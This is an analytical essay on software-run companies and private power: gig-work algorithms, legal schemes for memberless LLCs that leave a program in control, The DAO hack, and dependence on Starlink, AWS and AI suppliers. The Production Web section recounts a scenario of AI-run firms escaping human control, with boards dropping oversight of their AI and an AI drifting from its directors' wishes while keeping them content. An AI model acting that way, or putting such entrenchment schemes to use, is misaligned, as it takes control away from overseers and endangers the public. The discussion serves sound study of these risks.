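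Software also set the fare. It raised prices where ride requests exceeded the supply of drivers, and coloured those areas on the drivers' maps to attract them. Drivers kept 80% of the fare, so a trip that normally cost $10 paid them $12 instead of $8 when the price rose by half. Yet more than half of the drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed ignored these surges. The higher prices often ended before a driver could reach the area, and a driver already inside it might receive a request from outside, at the ordinary fare.

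After each trip, the passenger gave the driver up to five stars, and the company averaged the scores. A single low score affected new drivers' averages most. One new driver asked a forum for help with an average of 4.63 after 38 rides. With that many rides, getting one star instead of five lowers the average by about 0.11, compared with 0.02 after 200 rides. Drivers with averages below 4.7 worried about losing their work, since a low rating could lead the company to close their accounts immediately, which was called deactivation. Many drivers thought the scores were unfair because passengers marked them down for traffic jams, navigation errors and surge prices.

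Drivers learned to work around the system. One discovered that Lyft's software searched a wider area for drivers who had been waiting longer, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Some parked among other drivers, where requests were likely to go to someone else, so they could rest while collecting guaranteed hourly pay. Cooperation also depended on whether drivers saw a reason for an assignment. They often rejected a distant request if the map showed other cars closer to the passenger, but one accepted requests up to 17 miles away because he believed he was the nearest driver.

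Most of these drivers were content with how much control they had, and they valued choosing their own hours. But 19 of the 21 drove part-time, so the interviews are weak evidence about people who depended on the apps for a living.

Uber and Lyft classed drivers as independent contractors, which fits the legal test Coase described insofar as drivers chose when to work. After nine months of research on Uber, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) concluded in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* that the company still had significant indirect control over how drivers worked, based on information the drivers lacked. This resembles private rule in one respect, since a company set and enforced rules for people who were legally outsiders. However, drivers could leave fairly easily, and eleven of the 21 drivers already worked for both companies.

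### Six mechanisms of control

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed research of this kind from several disciplines. It used a scheme from Richard Edwards, who had argued in 1979 that employers control work by directing it, evaluating it and disciplining the people who do it. Kellogg and colleagues found two ways employers used software for each purpose. The table's example of rewarding comes from Lee and colleagues, and the other examples come from the review.

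| Purpose | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Restricting what workers can see or do | Uber hid a passenger's destination until the driver accepted |
| Direction | Recommending a course of action | A crisis helpline's software told volunteers which messages to answer first |
| Evaluation | Recording behaviour | Trucking firms logged speed, braking and idling |
| Evaluation | Rating performance | A firm combined scores from managers, peers and clients into one number |
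| Discipline | Replacing workers | Platforms shut out workers whose ratings fell too low |
| Discipline | Rewarding compliance | Ride-hailing firms guaranteed hourly pay to drivers who accepted most requests |

Employers used machines and rules to control workers long before they used software. An assembly line sets the pace of work, and a job description defines an office worker's duties. Kellogg and colleagues argue that software differs because it gathers more kinds of data, gives immediate feedback, responds to what its users do, and is harder to understand. At one telecommunications company, a program selected customers for sales staff to pursue but could not show the reasons for its choices. The staff worked on commission and often disagreed with those choices, so they only pretended to follow them. The company eventually fired many of them.

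Some of the efficiency gains were large. The helpline Crisis Text Line found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to signal a need for emergency help. It moved such messages up the queue, and the wait for people at high risk fell from 120 seconds to 39. The delivery company UPS, which tracked its drivers closely, estimated that saving each of them one minute a day was worth almost $15 million a year. These gains went to people in danger and to the employer, so efficiency figures alone cannot show whether workers were better off.

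Consistency could also help or harm workers. The Staten Island guidelines were meant to create a single approach across the warehouse, which could protect workers from a manager with favourites. Ride-hailing software treated every refusal alike, including those of women who turned down men without profile pictures at night because they feared for their safety. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that, without comparisons to earlier practice, researchers could not tell when algorithmic decisions were more or less biased than those they replaced. Their review catalogues what employers could do with software but does not estimate how many did it, and large surveys of employers came only later.

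### What people still decided

Executives chose what the software was for. If head office at the invented clothes shop raises the staffing rule from 20 customers per assistant to 25, the evening needs four assistants instead of five, and the budget falls from 44 hours a day to 40. A part-timer loses a shift, although the program and the forecast haven't changed. Amazon's managers likewise chose the five-minute gap and the 30-minute threshold. Such figures were decisions about how hard people should work, though workers could easily take them for technical settings.

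People also made the exceptions, though this became harder as companies relied more on software. Gap's store managers could rewrite a schedule by hand, and many did. If they went over their hours, head office emailed the whole district with their store highlighted in red. Some people there attributed managers' complaints about the program to "emotional scheduling", a phrase that software vendors had promoted. An Amazon manager could excuse a worker's idle minutes after a conversation on the warehouse floor. At Uber and Lyft, a few managers in each city oversaw hundreds or thousands of drivers, and drivers who emailed to explain why they had refused a passenger often got no reply.

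## Early designs and forecasts of companies without people, 1986 to 2022

Even at Uber and Lyft, executives set the rules and investors owned the shares. From the 1980s onwards, a few lawyers, programmers and AI researchers asked whether a company could operate without executives or investors. The lawyers found that this was probably possible in some American states. The AI researchers worried about what an economy full of such companies would do.

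### A corporation with nobody in it

In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a large company that gradually loses everyone connected with it. In Reyes's (2021) retelling, this "Personless Corporation" begins with ordinary shareholders, managers and workers. It buys back all its shares, so that it owns itself, and then replaces its workers with machines and its managers with computers. It still owns property and makes contracts. Dan-Cohen wanted to show that a corporation's legal rights cannot rest simply on the rights of the people inside it, since this one has no people.

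The story leaves out some legal obstacles. Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest American companies, does not let a corporation vote its own shares, so a company that had bought them all would have nobody to elect its board. Delaware also requires every director to be human. Britain requires at least one human director. Germany requires the managing directors of its standard private company to be human, and shareholders who knowingly let someone barred from the post run the business are liable for the damage.

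A rule that directors must be natural persons gives courts and shareholders somebody to hold responsible. But it covers only formal authority, so a director who approves whatever a program proposes still complies with it.

This requirement may also be easier to avoid than it looks. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) points out that Delaware's law puts a board in charge of every corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the law itself or in the corporation's founding certificate. LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, tested this in 2016 by forming a company called BA 230 Corporation. Its certificate stated that it would have no board and that another company, BA 230 LLC, would manage it. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. Acceptance by a filing office is weaker evidence than a court ruling, but it suggests that the requirement applies only to corporations that choose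 to have a board. That leaves the question of who or what may run the second company.

### Bayern's company without members

The second company in LoPucki's test was a limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, called members, set most of its internal rules in a private contract known as an operating agreement. Bayern (2021) argues that modern statutes have created a new kind of legal entity that such an agreement can govern almost by itself. If the agreement requires the company to follow a program's output, the program can in effect own property and make contracts.

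Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, defends a method he had first published in 2014. It has four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a program determines.
3. She transfers to the company the computers and intellectual property that the program needs.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

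Only the LLC is a legal person, and its operating agreement gives the program's output legal effect. The program can be simple. Bayern's examples include a broker of online storage and a network of vending machines that pays people in Bitcoin to restock it. The company would need a way to get a lawyer, because a company that fails to answer a lawsuit loses by default, but the founder could retain one before she left.

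The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected mainly to the fourth step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Bayern replied that the same statute lists circumstances in which a company without members need not dissolve, and that Virginia lets people form LLCs with no members. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even dissolution would only begin the process of winding up the company, which can take years.

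Bayern also had two alternatives in case a court sided with Scherer. In the first, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each the sole member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each company then still has a member, though not a human one. LoPucki doubted that an LLC could survive without members but thought this arrangement would work.

The second alternative keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers, each paid a small sum to join, and an operating agreement under which 990 of them must agree to any change, so eleven refusals can block it. The founder pays 20 of the members a little more to promise always to vote no. Even if everyone else agreed to a change, it could pass only if at least ten of the 20 broke their promise. A simpler version needs four people who support the project and a rule that they must act unanimously.

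Scherer also complained, more broadly, that judges would find the arrangement absurd. Bayern answered with a hypothetical in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000 and the neighbours discover who owns it eight months later, when it is worth $390,000. Bayern asks what a court could sensibly do, since returning the house to the seller, who has already been paid, would be unfair, and the neighbours have suffered no obvious legal wrong.

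This is a good argument against undoing old transactions, but a court could let the sale stand and still order the company to close. It would then have to decide who should receive the proceeds, since there would be no members to claim them. Bayern accepts that the state could regulate, sue or dissolve such a company like any other. His method removes the people inside the company who could override the program but leaves the state's powers intact. Those powers are useful only if officials know that a program controls the company, and operating agreements are private and not normally filed.

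### LoPucki's warning

Bayern saw few drawbacks in letting people experiment with such companies. He argued that a program could already do nearly everything with the help of one willing human. LoPucki thought the companies were dangerous because they lacked that human. He called them algorithmic entities, meaning companies in which a program makes every decision and nobody retains the ability to modify it.

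His first reason was that almost any human controller would have some limit, while a program without sympathy need not have one. He also argued that a government can deter a human-run company by threatening to jail the person in charge, but that this threat would not work on a program. Finally, a program can copy itself into new companies within hours. A criminal who wants ten front companies must either recruit ten people or use the same person for all of them, which gives courts a reason to treat the companies as one.

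LoPucki gave an example of how copies could protect a program against bans. Ten jurisdictions are each considering a ban on algorithmic entities, and each has a 90% chance of passing it. If a program has a copy in all ten, an average of one copy will survive. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance is lower if the jurisdictions follow each other's lead, as they might after a scandal.

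LoPucki did not expect governments to close the gap, because they compete to sell company charters. Company fees and taxes supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. A company can register in one place and operate in another, and the rules on who may control it come from the place where it is registered. A single permissive state could therefore make the restrictions in all the others ineffective. He added that most American states did not even ask who owned the companies they chartered.

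The point about competition between states is more persuasive than the one about ruthlessness. LoPucki was writing before companies could rent general-purpose AI models, and he imagined a program with only the ethical limits its founder chose to include. Park's experiment with business dilemmas suggests that a company run on a commercial model would be bound by some of the limits the model's developer built in, even if the company's founder didn't want them. A founder who trained her own model could still leave them out.

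Later legal writers have mostly tried to give such systems an owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers an automated newsletter that keeps collecting subscriptions and paying its bills after the record of its owner has disappeared. If it paid no tax, it could undercut newsletters that people own. Fagan proposes that whoever first gains control of such a system should own it, and that the government should pay a bounty if the system isn't otherwise worth capturing. *How to Count AIs* proposes an "A-corp", a company that AIs run and humans own, so that each AI's actions can be linked to a person. The A-corp keeps the human owner that Bayern's method removes, although an inattentive owner may not be much of an improvement on having none.

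### The DAO

Programmers tried to build such organisations without relying on company law. In 2013 Vitalik Buterin, then a teenager writing for *Bitcoin Magazine*, asked whether a company's mission could be turned into code that earned revenue, paid people for their work and found its own computers to run on. He called this a decentralised autonomous corporation, though the usual term became decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO.

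Buterin later helped create Ethereum, a blockchain that started operating in 2015. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single operator can alter it. Ethereum also stores programs, called smart contracts, that pay out its currency, ether, when certain conditions are met. Once a contract is running, its author normally cannot change it.

The best-known early attempt was The DAO, an investment fund that opened in April 2016 and raised around 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million. It had no directors and no legal registration. Investors received tokens and voted on which projects to finance, and the code sent money to the projects they chose. It was still far from a company without people, since the token holders made the decisions and human "curators" had to approve a project before it could receive money.

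On 17 June 2016 someone began to drain the fund. The code let investors leave with their share, but it sent the ether before updating their balance. An attacker who was owed 100 ether, for example, could withdraw it and then request it again before the balance fell to zero. Because the recorded balance was still 100, the code paid out another 100 each time. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, nearly a third of the fund, worth roughly $50 million to $60 million.

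Some users said that the attacker had done nothing wrong, because the code was the contract and had allowed the attack, but most disagreed. Another of the fund's rules locked the ether for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write a new version of the software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim their money. On 20 July, most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers switched to that version. A minority refused and kept the original ledger going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

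No government ordered this reversal. The people who wrote and ran the underlying software turned out to have real authority over an organisation supposedly governed only by its code. Their use of that authority caused a permanent split and broke the promise that nobody could alter the ledger. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the fund was less than three months old, the money was frozen, and hardly anyone depended on The DAO. Reversing the ledger would have been much harder if millions of wage and rent payments had since been made on it.

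### Software with executive titles

A few companies announced that software had joined their leadership. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. Romanova (2025), in *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, counts this as the first official case. In 2015, a World Economic Forum report predicted that an AI would first sit on a corporate board by 2026, so its forecasters either had not heard of VITAL or did not count it.

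They had good reason not to count it. Hong Kong law did not recognise a program as a director, and the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later described VITAL as an observer. The human directors did agree not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported it. This veto gave VITAL real authority over investments, though a minimum score in a spreadsheet would have had the same effect.

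In August 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named a program called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. Romanova lists Tang Yu simply as the subsidiary's CEO, but NetDragon described a more modest role that included serving as a data hub and analytical tool for daily decisions. People still ran the parent company. NetDragon's announcement did not say how often Tang Yu's decisions stood when a human manager disagreed. Both appointments are better evidence of what companies thought would attract attention than of what their software could do.

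### From the ascended economy to the Production Web

In 2016 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described what could happen if many companies without people traded mostly with each other. He called this an "ascended economy".

Alexander started with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive their children to football practice. Algorithms and robots replace the inventor, the workers and the chief executive one by one. Then investment funds that seek only growth replace the shareholders, and other automated companies that need batteries for their own machines replace the customers. The company is as busy as before, but it no longer makes batteries because of anything a person wants.

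In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) turned a similar idea into a detailed story about what he called the Production Web. He had worked as an algorithmic stock trader and as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

His story begins with "management assistant" software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that hold back fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they increasingly deal with each other. Firms in mining, construction, utilities and robotics eventually form a network that needs nothing from outside. Within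 a few years most of their human workers have left on generous terms.

For a long time everyone seems to benefit, because the companies sell people plenty of cheap goods. Boards can no longer tell whether their firms are serving humanity or just keeping it content. Competition law doesn't help, because it is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that something is wrong, nobody can stop the companies, whose facilities are well defended and supply basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

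Critch told the story four times, changing who did what.

| Version | What differs |
|---|---|
| 1a | Management software comes first. Companies abandon banks for digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. |
| 1b | Programming software comes first, and the automation of management follows. |
| 1c | Banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules grow faster, so stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. |
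| 1d | Fictional DAOs with bargaining software start the process and dominate the economy in little more than a year. |

In version 1c, people ask their governments to shut the network down, but the governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. This is close to private rule as the working test defines it, except that a network holds the power and no single firm dominates it.

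### A process that survives a change of cast

Critch used the repetition to draw attention to what he called a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

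In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. If one company's AI holds back for the sake of human welfare, that company loses business to a competitor that takes over its role. Critch concluded that giving every AI strong preferences against harming people would be valuable but probably not enough. Someone would also have to reduce the pressure, for instance through agreements that let companies slow down together.

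The mechanism is easiest to see in an example with two firms and invented figures. The firms share a yearly profit of 100, and each must decide whether its board will keep checking what its AI does. Checking costs a firm 5. A firm that stops checking loses 15 to bad decisions, but moving faster lets it take 20 of its rival's profit if the rival is still checking.

| One firm's profit | Rival keeps checking | Rival stops checking |
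|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps checking | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 20 − 5 = 25 |
| Firm stops checking | 50 + 20 − 15 = 55 | 50 − 15 = 35 |

Each firm earns more by stopping, whatever its rival does, so both stop and earn 35 each. If neither had stopped, each would have earned 45. Both boards can see this, but a firm that kept going alone would earn less than 35.

The result depends on how much speed is worth and who bears the harm. A firm gains by no longer checking decisions only if the added speed wins it more than 10 from its rival, because bad decisions would cost it 15 and it would save only 5 on checking. If speed won it only 8, both firms would keep checking. If outsiders bore 12 of the 15 in harm, the firm would lose only 3 by not checking and would save 5, so it would stop even without a competitor.

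Companies that automate too much may also do worse in real markets. One reader of Critch's post objected to his assumption that companies would always adopt the most efficient method, since large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel. In the scheduling trial at Gap, sales rose in stores whose managers usually overrode the software. Fagan observes that no corporation has eliminated managers' discretion, because circumstances change in ways nobody can specify beforehand. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that AI managers would be desirable only if they created more value than AI used as a tool. A company's competitive success might depend on much the same comparison, but only the value the company could keep would matter.

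Romanova, by contrast, expects the advantage to grow over time, as companies with effective AI management earn more and spend the extra money on better AI management. This is possible, but only if the AI first outperforms the managers it replaces. None of the early AI "executives" on Romanova's list provides evidence of that.

### Would an aligned firm still serve its shareholders?

Critch's post drew a long argument from other researchers in its comments. The best-known critic was Paul Christiano, who worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its owner or user wants. He asked why any company in the story would aim to maximise production. A company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders could automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any of them. It would then give the proceeds to its shareholders, who could spend them on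 food, clean air or anything else they wanted. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board that the economy was heading for disaster. Christiano thought companies that did neither had badly misaligned AI, and that the remedy was to fix the misalignment. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, also attributed the problem to misaligned AI.

Christiano also doubted that competition would quickly shrink humane owners' share of the economy. He imagined an economy in which people reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the loss is closer to a third. In either case, the owner would be vastly richer than at the start.

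Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that small imperfections add up. An AI with a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right would have practically no chance of getting a million right in a row. That is true, but it matters only if errors accumulate or a single one can be disastrous. Human managers make mistakes constantly, and companies survive by correcting them.

His better answer explained why the corrections might stop. At first, he suggested, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors' comments keep it close to what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from the directors' wishes, but they tell it to go ahead. Every company's board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to agree, and competition law may make agreement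 harder. The AI has obeyed its instructions throughout. This is the two-firm trap, and it resembles Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, who checks less as the pace increases.

Christiano was not persuaded. To him, an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the directors really want was a standard example of misalignment, so part of the disagreement was about what the word meant. Another commenter pointed to a more substantial difference, over how much work the checks would take. If a few people could review an AI's conduct in a couple of days, a company could keep doing the reviews, and rules or agreements might protect it from rivals that did not. If a proper review took a large fraction of the effort of training the AI, companies would be under far more pressure to skip it. Neither side had data on this in 2021.

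Another dispute was over whether shareholders' interests are a safe target. One commenter noted that a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live. An investor who owns shares in two rivals can lose money when one destroys the other. An AI that maximised the value of its company's shares could therefore leave their owners worse off. Christiano's argument gives people who own no shares no protection unless shareholders or governments act on their behalf.

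Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, thought governments would act. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for over $40 trillion of a world economy he put at more than $130 trillion, and China for over $14 trillion. He argued that these powers had regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their leaders had truthful AI advisers, they would learn of the danger in time, and they were few enough to reach a deal. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that, during this century, competition between two or more cultures would lead them to lose control of their technology and humanity to die out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3%.

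Shulman's argument is convincing as long as governments can act on the warning. To do so, the large powers he describes must still be able to close a company down without cutting off their own electricity, payments or communications. In version 1c of the Production Web, they gradually lose that ability during years when the companies' services are cheap and popular.

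## States come to depend on privately run systems, 2018 to 2026

Several governments have found that they could not quickly replace a particular supplier, though real governments are less helpless than those in Critch's story. In these cases, people made most of the important decisions and software carried them out. The cases are therefore good evidence about dependence, the third step towards private rule, but much weaker evidence about what an AI could do with that dependence.

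### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukrainian forces have used it to communicate, fly drones and direct artillery since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (Mishchenko, 2025) reports that Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, paid for by SpaceX, the American, Polish and German governments and other partners. Musk wrote in 2025 that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off".

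Three people told Reuters that in autumn 2022 Elon Musk ordered an engineer to cut Starlink coverage around Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Drones stopped sending video, artillery units could not correct their aim, and a military source blamed the cut for a failure to encircle Russian troops near Beryslav. Musk reportedly feared that a rapid Ukrainian advance would provoke a nuclear attack. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) noted that SpaceX disputed the report and that Musk had denied in 2024 that the company would do such a thing. According to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, Musk also refused in 2022 to let Ukraine use Starlink for an attack on Russian forces in Crimea.

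In February 2026 SpaceX used the same power to help Ukraine. Russian forces had been fitting smuggled Starlink terminals to their drones, so SpaceX agreed to deactivate any terminal in Ukraine not registered with a Ukrainian military or government platform (Kolomychenko, 2026). Ukraine controlled the list of registered terminals, but only SpaceX could block the others. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged that the block was already weakening Russian strikes on supply lines. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister told reporters that Russian units had "lost all control", according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*.

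The next restriction hurt Ukraine. Overnight into 14 October 2026, fast-moving Ukrainian drones began losing their connection to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, without notice, and some units cancelled missions. Stanciuc (2026), in *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'*, reports that terminals dropped out at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h. Ukraine's interceptors chase Russian jet-powered drones that fly at about 400 km/h, so an interceptor held to 161 km/h cannot keep up.

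Nobody took responsibility for the restriction. Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, set its limits. According to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026), two US officials told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House, but one senior official said it had not come from President Trump. Other sources in the administration denied any involvement. Relations between Washington and Kyiv were poor at the time, partly because of Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries.

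Service returned on 24 October but failed again in November. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 13 November that the speed limits covered the whole front line and the occupied territories (The Straits Times, *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine*, 2026). SpaceX told Ukraine that there were no restrictions, only a technical issue, but Zelensky did not believe this explanation. Two soldiers confirmed the limits in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). The dispute was still open on 2 December, when *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported Musk's position that he had restricted only Starlink.

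Ukraine has few alternatives to SpaceX's satellite network. The only large European one, Eutelsat's OneWeb, has more than 600 satellites, but Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, found that its terminals cost up to $10,000 and that even the new backpack model weighs about nine kilograms. The European Union does not expect to launch the first satellites of its own network, IRIS², until 2029. A SpaceX rocket carried Ukraine's first sovereign communications satellite into orbit on 1 October 2026.

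For Ukraine, Starlink comes close to meeting the test for private rule. SpaceX enforces its terms by cutting access, the army cannot stop using the service without heavy losses, and Kyiv can only ask for a reversal. But if the White House ordered the October speed limit, the US government was ruling through a company that Ukraine needed. In either case, a person chose the limit and software applied it to every drone at once.

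### A fault in Virginia

On 20 October 2025 a large part of the internet failed because two copies of one program interfered with each other. Amazon traced the failure to DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services use, in its Virginia data centres. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, rents out computers and storage. Synergy Research estimated that it had about 29% of the world market at the time, compared with 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google.

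Software maintains the list of network addresses that customers' computers use to find DynamoDB. One program writes updated lists, and several copies of a second program put them into use and delete old ones. That night one copy ran unusually slowly. Another copy installed a newer list and began deleting old ones, just as the slow copy overwrote the newer list with an outdated one. The clean-up then deleted the outdated list, which was now in use. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and engineers had to repair the damage by hand because the software could not.

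They restored the addresses in under three hours, but other services that had failed as a result took until the following afternoon to recover, about fourteen and a half hours after the outage began. In Britain, customers lost access to the tax authority's online services and to several banks. Ministers could do little except stay in touch with Amazon. The company switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the problem.

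The outage gives an idea of the harm a government would do to its own citizens by ordering a large cloud supplier to stop operating. It was not itself a form of rule, because no one set a rule or made a threat that night. Leaving a supplier gradually is also hard. Britain's competition authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the British cloud market and that fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier in a year.

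### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions made it illegal for American companies to provide him with services. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

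Who disconnected Khan is disputed. Microsoft said it never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and was in contact with the court throughout the process that ended in the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both versions can be true if the court removed Khan's account to protect everyone else's, but neither side has published enough to settle the question. Either way, people made the decision under an American order. The Netherlands, which hosts the court, had no comparable way to order the account restored.

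The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in October 2025 that the International Criminal Court would respond to this risk by replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. The switch protects the court's documents better than its staff. The French judge Nicolas Guillou, whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that he had also lost his accounts with companies such as Amazon and PayPal.

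### The Pentagon changes its AI supplier

In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept those terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he declared its models a "supply chain risk". His department then ordered their removal within 180 days.

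The Pentagon argued that it depended on a company that could alter its models' guardrails. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Officials said both raised concerns that Anthropic might disable the software. Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch" and that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

Two courts reached different conclusions because the Pentagon had made its two designations under different laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that motive did not matter under the broader law.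 It also held that the absence of a switch did not matter, since Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon could not keep using old ones forever. Park's experiment measured this kind of influence over a client, which in this case is the state.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforced its terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

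In practice the state has already prevailed. The Pentagon's technology chief said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to move the rest by the end of the month, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The 180-day deadline passed on 2 September, so the change took slightly longer than ordered, but still only months. Rival models were available, which made the override practical. Anthropic puts its own losses in the billions, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

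The US government also acted to prevent future refusals. A presidential memo in June required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. That same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models. Developers in India lost access overnight and, like Ukraine, had no say in a decision made in the United States.

### Rents from a shared program

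RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. When the US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, it said RealPage had about 80% of the market for such software. Competing landlords gave RealPage figures they would normally keep secret, including how many flats were about to fall empty and the rents on signed leases, which can differ from advertised rents. The software used the pooled figures to forecast demand and recommend a price for each type of flat every day.

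An example with invented figures shows why pooling data could raise rents. A landlord has 100 flats at $2,000 a month and fills 98 of them, which brings in $196,000. If she alone raises the rent to $2,100, tenants go elsewhere, she fills only 90, and her income falls to $189,000. If the other buildings nearby raise their rents too, she fills 94 and earns $197,400. She gains from the increase only if her rivals also raise their rents, and a program that advises all of them from the same data makes that more likely, even if the landlords never contact each other.

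Landlords kept the formal right to reject the rents that RealPage's software recommended. But the Justice Department alleged that the software could accept recommendations automatically, that managers had to give a reason for rejecting one, and that RealPage's advisers pressed them to comply. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations, while RealPage later said that they accepted fewer than half of those for new leases. Even a rejected recommendation could affect rents, since a manager who rejected $2,100 might settle on $2,070.

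The cost to tenants is also uncertain. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat. They also found that buildings using such software cut rents faster in a downturn, which suggests that some of its effect was better pricing. In December 2024, the White House's economic advisers put the added rent at $70 a month. Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination.

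RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and from training on such data until it is at least a year old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that discouraged price cuts, and accept an outside monitor. A month earlier, New York had banned landlords from using such software to coordinate rents. Governments could restrict the software without any risk of losing housing, though they did so three years after journalists described it. Tenants had less choice, at least in one Seattle neighbourhood that ProPublica examined, where ten managers ran 70% of the flats and all ten used RealPage.

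### Sellers on Amazon

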